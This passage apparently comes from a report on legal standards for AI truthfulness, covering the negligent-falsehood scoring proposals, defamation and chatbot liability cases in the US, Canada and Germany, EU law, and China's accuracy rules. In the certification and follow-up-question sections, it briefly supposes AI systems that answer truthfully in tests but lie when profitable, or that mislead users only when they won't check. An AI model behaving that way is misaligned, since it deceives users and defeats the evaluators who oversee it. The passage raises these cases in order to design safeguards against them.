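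This method needs many similar systems to compare, so it may not work in a new field or in one that a single product dominates. It also fails if all the systems in a field have the same incentive to exaggerate, as hat-selling systems might. Evaluators could build an honest hat-selling system for comparison, but doing this for every trade would be expensive. They would also have to decide how much weight the system should give to selling hats.

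The other method uses accuracy scores. Evaluators give the statement a score between 0 and 1, which for a clear claim is the probability that it is true. A group of benchmark AI systems, trained to predict the evaluators' scores, also scores the statement. These systems have limited computing resources so that they represent what it is fair to expect of AI at the time. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the statement is a negligent falsehood. The table applies this test to the claim that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, using an invented threshold of 0.3 and invented scores.

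| Situation | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product information says that the hat blocks only UVB | 0.05 | 0.15 | Negligent falsehood |
| The manufacturer's information wrongly says that it blocks all ultraviolet light, and only a later laboratory test reveals the error | 0.05 | 0.6 | False but not negligent |
| The hat is made of a new fabric that really does block almost all ultraviolet light, which the benchmark doubts | 0.95 | 0.2 | Neither |

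In the second situation, the benchmark systems had the same misleading information as the hat seller, so they did not detect the error either. The result would be different if the shop had the laboratory test in its files but failed to give it to its chatbot.

The test needs an exception for statements of probability. If evaluators put the chance of rain at 10% and the benchmark gives 50%, a system that gives 30% is wrong, but its error is smaller than the benchmark's, so Evans and colleagues would not treat its forecast as negligent.

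The score method is easier to extend to new fields because the benchmark systems only have to judge statements about hats, not sell hats. But people usually find it easier to compare the accuracy of two statements than to score each one consistently, and small differences in scoring could decide whether a statement falls above or below the threshold.

Both tests become stricter over time without any change in the law, because comparison systems detect more errors as AI improves. A later benchmark might check the manufacturer's information against independent tests and score the hat claim at 0.2 instead of 0.6, which would make the same sentence negligent. Regulators could also raise the threshold. Evans and colleagues want requirements to start lenient and rise as truthfulness becomes cheaper to achieve, so that compliance costs do not drive useful systems off the market. They would set a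 minimum from the beginning where falsehoods are especially dangerous, even if no system could yet meet it. An unaltered product may therefore comply one year and break the rule the next.

### Scoring a whole system

Evaluators can also use these judgements to assess a system as a whole, most obviously by measuring how often it states negligent falsehoods. But if they divide the number of these falsehoods by the total number of claims, a developer can improve the score by making the system add obvious truths to every answer. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several measures to make this harder.

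A simple count also treats a slight exaggeration like an outright invention. Averaging accuracy scores has a similar problem, because many half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how bad each claim is with the formula (1 − accuracy)^a, which gives 1 for an obvious falsehood (accuracy 0) and 0 for a clearly stated truth (accuracy 1). A higher value of a makes the claims in between count less.

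If one system states ten half-truths, each with an accuracy of 0.5, and another tells one clear lie, which system scores worse depends on the exponent a. The lie counts as 1. If a = 1, each half-truth counts as 0.5, so the ten add up to 5 and the first system scores five times worse. If a = 4, each counts as 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so the ten add up to 0.625 and the second system scores worse. The two systems score equally when a is about 3.3.

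Evans and colleagues prefer to emphasise severe falsehoods because evaluators can identify them more reliably and systems can avoid them more easily. A system that is unsure can say so or decline to answer. But the most obviously false statements are not always the most harmful. Many shoppers would believe a false claim that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, but few would believe that it makes them immune to sunburn for life. When a is high, a developer could improve its system's score by replacing a few absurd errors with a larger number of believable ones.

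A system can also score well on average while telling a rare but serious lie. For example, it might say that ten statements are each 90% likely when nine are clearly true and one is clearly false. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have badly misled people about the false one. Evans and colleagues therefore also want evaluators to search for the worst things a system will say. They doubt that any system like today's could avoid every negligent falsehood under such a search, since some unusual inputs will probably always produce strange answers. They suggest a weaker requirement, that a system must never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. Evaluators could test this by finding a false answer, asking automated follow-up questions and checking whether the system corrects itself.

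### Certification and adjudication

Evans and colleagues think a truthfulness standard could rest on certification, adjudication, or both. Certification assesses a whole system before release, while adjudication usually judges a challenged statement afterwards. The two have different requirements and risks.

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Full access to the system before release | A record of the statement and its context |
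| Technical ability needed | Judging how truthful a whole system is | Judging large numbers of statements quickly |
| Condition for having an effect | People treat certified systems differently from others | People challenge many statements, and breaches bring penalties |
| Main institutional difficulty | Ensuring that the released system is the certified one | Gathering local evidence about a questionable statement |
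| Main risks | Certifiers may block new designs that they do not know how to assess, or require "brainwashed" systems | Poor decisions may discourage original ideas, or censors may take control of individual claims |

A certifier's test conversations may differ from customers' real conversations. A dishonest developer could exploit the difference by building a system that tells the truth in tests and lies when lying is profitable. Evans and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Adjudication avoids this problem because it deals with real conversations. To combine the advantages of certification and adjudication, evaluators could search a new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, with users' consent. Independent organisations could also try to provoke released systems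 into making false statements and publish the results, much as consumer groups test products.

A user cannot easily confirm that the system answering her questions is the one that passed the test. Computer scientists call the general problem remote attestation, and Evans and colleagues knew of no complete solution that avoided trusting some part of the distant computer. Their practical alternative is to audit companies occasionally and withdraw certification from any that have switched systems. A user would then only need to confirm which company runs the system and whether the certifier still lists that company.

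Certification could be voluntary, like a quality label, and depend on customers preferring certified products. It could also be compulsory in an app store, an industry or a whole country, with exceptions for researchers who study untruthful systems. A broad compulsory rule would let people trust a system without looking for a certificate, but any mistake in the standard would affect many more products.

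### Follow-up questions

Neither method catches a system that misleads people with true statements. For this, Evans and colleagues rely on truthfulness amplification, in which users ask a system about its own earlier answers. A user could ask the system whether she would change her mind if she researched the subject for a day. An independent firm could publish its judgements about which AI conversations were misleading, and users could ask the system whether that firm would object to the last three minutes of their conversation. If the firm had a long public record, evaluators could work out what it would have decided and so check whether the system's answer was true.

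Users can also ask follow-up questions to catch honest mistakes. A patient might ask about a medicine in several ways and check that the answers agree, or ask whether an answer would meet a stricter standard of accuracy than the law requires. Repeated questions help only if the system's errors are at least partly independent, because a system that has learned a wrong dose may give it every time.

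Developers can train a system to admit mistakes when asked. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on short conversations that began with a school-level factual question the model could answer. The model's first answer was correct in some conversations and false in others. For example, the user might ask for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease, which is necrosis, and the model would answer "apoptosis". The user then asked whether the answer was right, and the model answered truthfully. This is close to the behaviour that amplification needs. But the models already knew the correct answers, and in practice people most need a warning when the system doesn't know that it is wrong.

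Even users who ask such questions will not check every answer. A system that has detailed information about a user may be able to predict when she will check, and mislead her only when she won't. A certificate could make this worse by giving her more confidence in all the system's statements, including misleading truths that the standard does not cover. Automated questioning during certification would help because it does not depend on individual users being suspicious, but certifiers would still have to anticipate how a system might mislead people.

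### Truth and credibility

Evaluators can judge a statement only against what they believe after investigating, not against the truth itself, so in practice the standard requires systems to be credible to evaluators. Developers who want to pass will train their systems to score well. This makes the systems more truthful when the evaluators are right, but it also rewards systems for repeating the evaluators' mistakes, and it may teach them to sound convincing on questions that evaluators find hard to check.

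Evans and colleagues use an example to explain why some industries might oppose the standard, but it also shows how the standard could discourage true claims. In mid-2020, a public health agency might have wanted an AI system to tell people that COVID-19 was airborne. The claim was correct, but evaluators at the time might have judged it unacceptably likely to be false. If penalties were high, the agency would have taken a risk by using AI to say it.

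The proposal includes several protections against such errors. The agency's system could have said that the virus seemed to be airborne and that many experts disagreed. Evaluators could have reconsidered as evidence accumulated and cancelled any penalty. The standard also focuses on severe falsehoods, which are mostly claims that any well-informed person would reject, and evaluators seldom get these wrong. These protections do less to prevent deliberate political control of the evaluators.

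The objection is weak for returns policies, prices and well-established science, where credibility and truth nearly always coincide. It is much stronger where a mistaken belief is widespread, because few people will ask evaluators to reconsider it. Until they do, systems may state the truth only with caveats that make it sound less certain than it is. Calling certified systems "credible" instead of "truthful" would at least tell users more accurately what a certificate means.

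### Errors that most systems share

The tests of negligence compare AI systems with one another, so they are weakest against errors that most systems make. There is good evidence that such errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public rankings of language models. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the other ranking, which covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

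Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more likely to share errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect by comparing models' answers.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the other models. The marking model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked down their correct answers where its own were wrong. An evaluation process that relies heavily on AI could therefore miss a shared falsehood, first by judging it true and then by finding that other systems agree.

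The best systems still avoid many errors that weaker ones make. In the multiple-choice test on Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues, the weakest model answered 57.7% of the questions correctly and the best answered 90.5%, so the best model was right and the weakest was wrong on at least 32% of the questions. This suggests improving the standard by asking whether the best available system would have done better, rather than whether almost all systems would have, which excuses most shared errors. The change would catch any error that the best system avoids, although it would demand more of every provider.

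Human evaluators can also discover an error that every AI system has missed. Under the standard, they could not penalise the systems that had already made it, but they could publish a correction. Systems that can search for information would then have access to the correction and would be negligent if they repeated the error.

### Weak systems

Evans and colleagues say that the test must not depend on the abilities of the system that made the statement. Otherwise, unscrupulous companies would have a reason to deploy cheap systems that cannot recognise their own mistakes, or systems that merely seem weak, to avoid responsibility. The hat seller's excuse therefore fails if other sales systems would have answered correctly, even if the seller's own system is too crude to understand the question.

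Choosing which systems to compare is then difficult. If evaluators compare a small free model only with other small free models, weak systems will mostly pass. If they compare it with the most advanced systems, small developers may be unable to comply, and people who cannot afford an advanced system may be left with none. A weak system can avoid negligent falsehoods by answering "I don't know", but only if it has some ability to recognise when it lacks the answer. Evans and colleagues would compare systems designed for similar purposes and limit the benchmark's computing resources. They do not specify the limit, which would largely determine which companies could comply.

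### Whether regulators have adopted the standard

No regulator appears to have adopted the standard. Regulators have mostly adapted existing consumer law instead. Evans and colleagues recommended starting with experiments in narrow fields, where evaluators could learn what worked before any law depended on their evaluations.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on AI companies that manipulate their systems' behaviour in ways consumers would not reasonably expect. The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that the proposal applies the agency's usual test of whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Hallucinations and technical errors would not automatically break the law, but deliberately changing factual answers without adequately telling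 users could, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

In the hat example, a claim about ultraviolet light that the sales system simply made up would violate the negligent-falsehood standard if other systems would have avoided it, but it would not automatically be a violation under the FTC proposal. If the company had secretly instructed the system to exaggerate, the FTC could act because of what the company did, whether or not other systems would have made the same claim.

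The UK CMA's guidance is closer to the proposed standard in one respect, since it expects AI agents to answer accurately about prices, products and consumers' rights. But it has no process for establishing ground truth, and it does not excuse a business for errors that current AI could not have recognised.

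## Liability for false statements and the proposed duty to tell the truth

People can sometimes sue a company when its AI system generates a false statement about them or gives them false information. Each claim concerns a particular statement, so these laws can work as output duties, though many also require fault. Fault is hard to judge because usually nobody at the company knew of the statement until the victim complained. Courts in the United States, Canada and Germany have handled this differently.

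### An invented accusation in Georgia

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters was not a party to the suit, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains. He sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. The court refused to dismiss the case at the outset, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

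The judge gave three reasons for ruling against Walters, each sufficient on its own, according to Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact about Walters. Second, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had not proved any harm, and he admitted in his deposition that the output had not damaged him. He could not claim punitive damages either, because Georgia law required him to ask OpenAI for a correction or retraction first, and he never did (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

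In American defamation law, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. This is very hard to prove when nobody at the AI company has seen the statement. Judge Cason treated Walters as a public figure because of his large audience, but held that he met neither standard.

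Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew ChatGPT made mistakes and released it anyway. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the judge's answer that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistaken output, however much care it took to reduce errors, which would be strict liability instead of negligence. Under her reasoning, a better-prepared claimant might still succeed by identifying a specific precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and OpenAI did not. But OpenAI holds most of the evidence for this, such as internal test results.

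### Claims that other people believed

Walters was a weak test of the law because Riehl did not publish the claim and Walters lost nothing by it. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says its customers did believe a false statement. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers told the company they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

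The solar company Wolf River and four of its officers sued Google for defamation in March 2025. They want Google to remove allegedly false statements from its autocomplete suggestions and its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results (Minnesota Lawyer, *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims*, 2025). A letter served with the complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had applied too late to move it to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judge did not decide whether Google was at fault. If the state court treats Wolf River as a private business, the company will probably need to prove only negligence.

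Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for at least $15 million. He says Google's AI models falsely linked him to a white nationalist and invented sexual assault allegations against him, citing news articles that do not exist. As a public figure, he would normally have to prove actual malice. Unlike Walters, he says he told the company about false statements and it failed to stop them. Google replied that most of his claims concerned hallucinations in Bard, an early chatbot that it worked to correct in 2023. The suit raises the question of whether a company that has received a complaint "knows" that its model's later statements are false, even if the wording differs.

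### Wrong information given to a customer

A customer who relies on a company's own chatbot has an easier case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

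Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

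Deciding fault posed little difficulty in the Air Canada case because the airline wrote the policy that its chatbot misstated and could easily have checked the answer. OpenAI would have had to check claims about every person whom users might ask about. The tribunal applied a negligence standard, but it treated the wrong answer as strong evidence of carelessness because Air Canada had not shown what steps it took to keep the chatbot accurate. In practice, this came close to imposing a duty to give correct answers.

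### German orders to stop a false statement

Under German law, a court can, without finding fault, order a person to stop making a statement that infringes someone's rights, but damages normally require intent or negligence. Associations and companies can seek such orders to protect their reputations.

Campact, a German campaigning association, used it against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. In August 2025 Grok's account on the social network X told a user that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true. LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court, gave xAI an opportunity to respond, but the company offered no evidence, so the court treated the claim as false. On 23 September 2025 the court issued an interim injunction, with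 a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The court held that xAI was responsible for Grok's statements, even though a machine had written them, because xAI had adopted them as its own by presenting them on the account. That rule also covers false statements that no employee has seen. However, xAI did not contest the facts, and an interim order carries less weight than a final judgment.

A Munich court gave a much fuller explanation in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews described a publisher as dishonest. Users who typed Verlagshaus24 into Google saw the German word for "scam" among the suggested search terms. Those who selected it saw an overview stating that the publisher was known for dubious practices, trapped customers in subscriptions and often changed its name. The overview had confused the publisher with unconnected firms. The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google on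 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later, a similar overview was still appearing.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and had to act only on obvious violations. It relied on earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. One, from 2013, concerned autocomplete suggestions that added "fraud" and "Scientology" to a businessman's name. The court held that Google did not have to filter its suggestions in advance, but had to prevent similar violations once it knew of one.

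On 28 May 2026 the Munich court, LG München I (2026), held that Google was directly responsible for the overviews. They organised and reworded the search results, and some of their claims appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source they cited did not mention the publishers. Google alone controlled the system and could have compared its summaries with the pages beneath them. The court added that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, so the special protection for search engines need not extend to them. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

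The court granted most of what the publishers asked for. It classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which cannot be true or false, but banned it because it rested on the false claim of a connection with the other firms. Google pointed to real complaints on review sites, but the court found these did not support the claims about the connection or the subscription traps. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

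### Careless design, notice or strict liability

A court that wants to require fault can examine the system's design instead of the false statement itself. The claimant must then show that the developer left out a reasonable safeguard, such as a check for a reliable source before the system accuses a named person of a crime. This rewards companies that take care, but gives nothing to the victim of an error that a careful company failed to prevent. Under the proposed standard against negligent falsehoods, the question would instead be whether comparable AI systems could have recognised the error, whatever precautions the company took.

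Liability could instead depend on notice. After a complaint, the company knows about the false statement and can reasonably be asked why its system keeps repeating it. But the victim has to discover the statement first, and Wolf River found out only after customers had left. A language model is also harder to correct than a web page, because it can express the same falsehood in new words. If the company blocks a person's name, users lose true information about that person and everyone else with the same name. A company that fears liability may also remove true statements whenever someone objects to them.

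Strict liability is best for victims because they do not have to prove anything about how the company behaved. But, as Judge Cason pointed out, it would also cover every error that no available technique could prevent. A developer with hundreds of millions of users might respond by stopping its system from discussing living people, or by allowing it to discuss only famous ones.

The German rulings avoid much of this problem because they impose strict liability only for orders to stop making a false statement. Such an order takes away little that the company had a right to publish. German courts also fine a company for breaching the order only if it was at fault, and by then it knows exactly which statement to prevent. The Munich court suggested that a company might not have to check a statement until someone complains, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained.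 For statements that harm reputations, a good compromise would be for courts to order the company to stop without requiring proof of fault, and to award damages if it designed the system carelessly or ignored a complaint. Strict liability is easier to justify for statements about a company's own prices and policies because the company already has the correct information.

### How much a warning counts

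The Georgia ruling gave considerable weight to warnings. Judge Cason noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes provides inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The warnings helped show that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the claim. Wolf River's customers were in a different position if they read the summary as an ordinary search result and acted on it.

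Air Canada's chatbot had given Moffatt a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal said customers have no reason to think one part of a website more reliable than another. In Hamburg, Grok's description of its statements as based on facts counted against the company, because it would lead users to give them particular weight.

In the Munich case, Google argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not excuse it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without the article. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link, and that the ones at issue contained no hint that they might be unreliable.

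These rulings are partly consistent, because a warning can prevent the harm if it stops someone from believing a falsehood. A general warning works poorly on people who have no other reason to doubt the answer. It also does not protect the person the statement is about, who never agreed to the warning and may never see it.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. An authority can enforce this without proof that anybody believed the data or lost money.

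noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, relied on this principle in a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it told him that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. On 20 March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model.

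The accuracy principle combines an output duty with a conduct duty, because the data must be correct but the duty to correct it extends only to reasonable steps. OpenAI relies on disclaimers, but in 2024 a task force of the EU's data protection authorities concluded that warnings about ChatGPT's errors, though useful, did not satisfy the principle. It is harder to say whether a model "holds" inaccurate data about someone when it produces a false sentence only in reply to certain questions. Regulators have been slow to decide. When noyb filed the Norwegian complaint, Ireland's authority was still working on noyb's April 2024 complaint, made in Austria, about a public figure's date of birth.

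The GDPR protects only people, so the Munich court could not apply it to the two publishers. It also does not cover false statements about a medicine or a historical event.

### Defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defective product, even if nobody proves they were at fault. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. Neither financial loss nor invasion of privacy alone creates liability, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt or Holmen unless they had also suffered one of the listed kinds of damage.

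A false answer can cause physical injury, for example if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Even then, the claimant might lose, because the directive's recitals say that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar distinction under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like that advice or a fault in a medical device.

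### Careless speech

All these claims require an identifiable victim, and careless speech often has none. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, count speech as careless if it answers a factual question in a way that an average user would reasonably take as true and has at least one of these defects:

- It contains a false or invented claim.
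- It draws mainly on one viewpoint where there are several established ones.
- It is correct but leaves out vital context.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty.
- It does not refer to sources.
- It gives references that are invented or not based on the text they name.
- It summarises its sources inaccurately.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" focuses on subtle errors and one-sided answers more than obvious hallucinations, because only an expert would notice them. It describes an immediate harm, when a reader forms a false belief, and a cumulative one, as many slightly wrong or one-sided answers make public knowledge less reliable and less varied. A model tends to repeat the most common view in its training text, so minority accounts of history may become harder to find. Filters against offensive content can add to this if they stop a model from discussing violence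 against a minority.

Wachter and colleagues use the Scots edition of Wikipedia to illustrate how errors spread. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up English words one at a time and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people read the pages, so the errors survived. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, and when the researchers asked ChatGPT to write Scots, it produced English spelled to suggest an accent. A future author who used such a model could add convincing mistakes to Wikipedia, and later models would learn from them.

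The example shows how this can happen, but not how often or how much damage it does. Wachter and colleagues say the collective harm cannot yet be fully described. Their evidence that training on generated material makes models worse comes mainly from image systems, but they expect the same for text. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer. This gives some support to the worry about uniformity, since people who consult several models may see the same error each time.

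### The gap in European law

Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for an existing duty that could cover careless speech. They found duties to be truthful in particular fields, such as advertising, but no general duty. The table lists the areas they examined and notes later changes in the law.

| Area of law | What it offers | Why careless speech escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | States can restrict speech that harms another person's rights, for example to reputation | It protects incorrect statements too, and the European Court of Human Rights has found no right to be free from false content |
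| Press, broadcasting and advertising | Journalists must provide reliable information, and advertisers must not mislead | A chatbot provider does not clearly count as a journalist, lacks a broadcaster's editorial control, and is mostly not advertising |
| Archives and libraries | National laws require accurate records | They apply to chatbots only by analogy |
| Science and education | Researchers must be honest, and state teaching must be objective | Much of this is non-binding or national, and it is unclear whether providers count as researchers or teachers |
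| Economic rights | The EU can restrict business in the public interest, as it does to protect health | No court has yet treated the truth of AI output as such an interest |
| AI Act | Chatbots must identify themselves, and providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks | It does not require true output |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation without proof of fault | It requires injury or damage to property or data |
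| AI Liability Directive | A proposal to make it easier to prove fault and causation | Victims still had to prove concrete harm, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 |
| Digital Services Act | Large platforms must reduce the risks of disinformation | It covers services that carry other people's content, while a language model creates its own |

Most human rights duties also bind governments, not companies. A government may have to protect a right by passing laws for companies, but only if people are first shown to have a right to hear the truth. Among these rights, Wachter and colleagues consider those concerning archives and libraries the most promising comparison, because people use chatbots to look things up. The comparison is imperfect because an archive keeps accurate records without vouching for every claim in them.

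"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" treats the German autocomplete ruling as the most useful of the material it reviews. In that 2013 case, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that users expect Google's suggestions to have some real connection with the name they typed, even though the suggestions came from other people's searches. Users have at least as much reason to expect a chatbot's answer to have a real connection with their question. The Munich ruling bears out part of the paper's prediction, since it extended liability to AI-written text and went further than the 2013 case. But it protected only the reputation of two named companies, so nobody would have a claim over a one-sided account of the French Revolution.

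### The proposed duty

Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would bind providers of general-purpose models, specialised models such as medical chatbots, and commercial products built on either. Providers would have to align their models better with the truth and make a wide, representative range of sources one of their design goals. Possible measures include training on reliable sources, displaying uncertainty, using long-term expert feedback, and arranging outside audits.

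"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" calls for open, democratic processes so that no government or company decides alone what is true. It does not propose an official body of approved facts. The proposal draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a claim earns acceptance when people can question it freely, on equal terms and without deception or coercion. Providers currently prevent much of this questioning by revealing little about their training data and how they reward a model's answers, and the models often cannot give evidence for what they say. An open process would let outsiders see and dispute the providers' choices.

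A fair process can still produce a wrong answer. Members of the public might, for example, vote for a model to describe a vaccine falsely. Voting would also favor the majority view, which Wachter and colleagues fear models already repeat too often. Public participation is more useful for deciding which subjects need expert review or identifying which traditions a model neglects. Specialists would still have to judge whether particular claims are correct.

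### What a provider would have to do, and who could enforce it

Most of the proposal by Wachter and colleagues fits a conduct duty better than an output duty. The phrase "a duty to tell the truth" does suggest an output duty, and they say that providers could become liable when their models produce careless speech. But "minimise" implies that some careless speech will remain, and they argue that language models inevitably produce it because of how they work. If each instance were a breach, every provider would break the law every day. By the definition above, even answering "Paris" to a question about the capital of France would arguably be careless speech, because the answer gives no source.

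This is a conduct duty, so it avoids Judge Cason's objection to strict liability. A provider that took proper care would comply even if its chatbot got a date wrong. The duty needs a standard for how much care is enough. A provider could adopt every measure on the list and show little improvement. To prevent this, a regulator could also set targets for the whole system, such as requiring that nearly all the references it gives exist and support the claims beside them. That would be an output duty, but a single error would not breach it.

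Private lawsuits are unsuited to enforcing the proposed duty. If a chatbot gives a million pupils the wrong date for a treaty, none of them loses money, and a pupil who lost a mark could hardly prove that the chatbot was the cause. Wachter and colleagues compare careless speech with environmental harm, which also builds up from many small contributions. Under environmental law, public authorities limit emissions and inspect factories, so they need not trace each illness to a particular factory. An authority could likewise check a sample of a chatbot's answers without waiting for a victim. Italy's competition authority did not have to identify a user harmed by a hallucination before opening its case against DeepSeek.

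Careless speech is harder to measure than pollution. Inspectors can agree on the amount of sulphur dioxide in the air, but Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless speech. There would be little disagreement about invented references, misquoted sources and wrong dates, so an authority could begin with these. There would be much more about which schools of thought a model should include in an account of a war. A provider trying to meet a requirement for balance might also give fringe theories more space than the evidence justifies. For balance, requiring providers to publish how they choose and weight their sources would be safer, although this disclosure duty would leave the answers themselves unregulated.

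## China's requirement of accurate and reliable content

In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed requiring everything a public chatbot generated to be true and accurate, the kind of general duty that Wachter and colleagues could not find in European law. Three months later the regulator settled for requiring effective measures to improve accuracy. A strict duty remains only for content that the law prohibits, and the official tests cover such content much more closely than factual errors.

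### From true content to effective measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. China already had rules on AI-generated media, but the CAC had written them mainly to address deepfakes. In DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of experts' reactions to the draft, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the regulator rushed out new rules better suited to text. He adds that requiring truth makes sense for language models but not for images. The draft applied to both text and images, and its accuracy clause made no exception for fiction.

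The main requirement in the draft rules was that generated content "shall be true and accurate", as translated in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). The same clause also required measures against false information. The final version dropped the requirement that content be true and accurate, and softened the duty to take measures. Article 4(5) of the final text requires providers to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to increase the accuracy and reliability of content (AGORA's English copy, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) made similar changes elsewhere.

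| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| False information | Content may not contain any | The ban covers "fake and harmful" information, in a list of content that laws and regulations prohibit |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
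| Response to bad output | Filter any content that breaches the rules, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties where no other law provides them | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension, but no fine |

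The final measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, set no error rate and do not specify how much accuracy must improve. The word "effective" might seem to restore a duty of result, since a measure that prevents no errors is hardly effective, but an authority would find it hard to prove a breach against a provider that used the same techniques as its competitors.

### Why the regulator changed the wording

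Critics of the draft doubted that any company could comply. Kimball Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, pointed out that language models learn patterns from text that may be inaccurate. He also objected that the draft did not define truth. For example, it was unclear whether an incomplete answer, which can mislead as badly as a false one, would count as untrue.

Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, thought the training-data clause might push Chinese developers to build better filters, but would more likely leave them struggling to assemble the enormous datasets they needed. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) reports that Chinese companies and lawyers had similar doubts. Developers take much of their data from the open internet, and some of it is AI-generated, so nobody can vouch for all of it.

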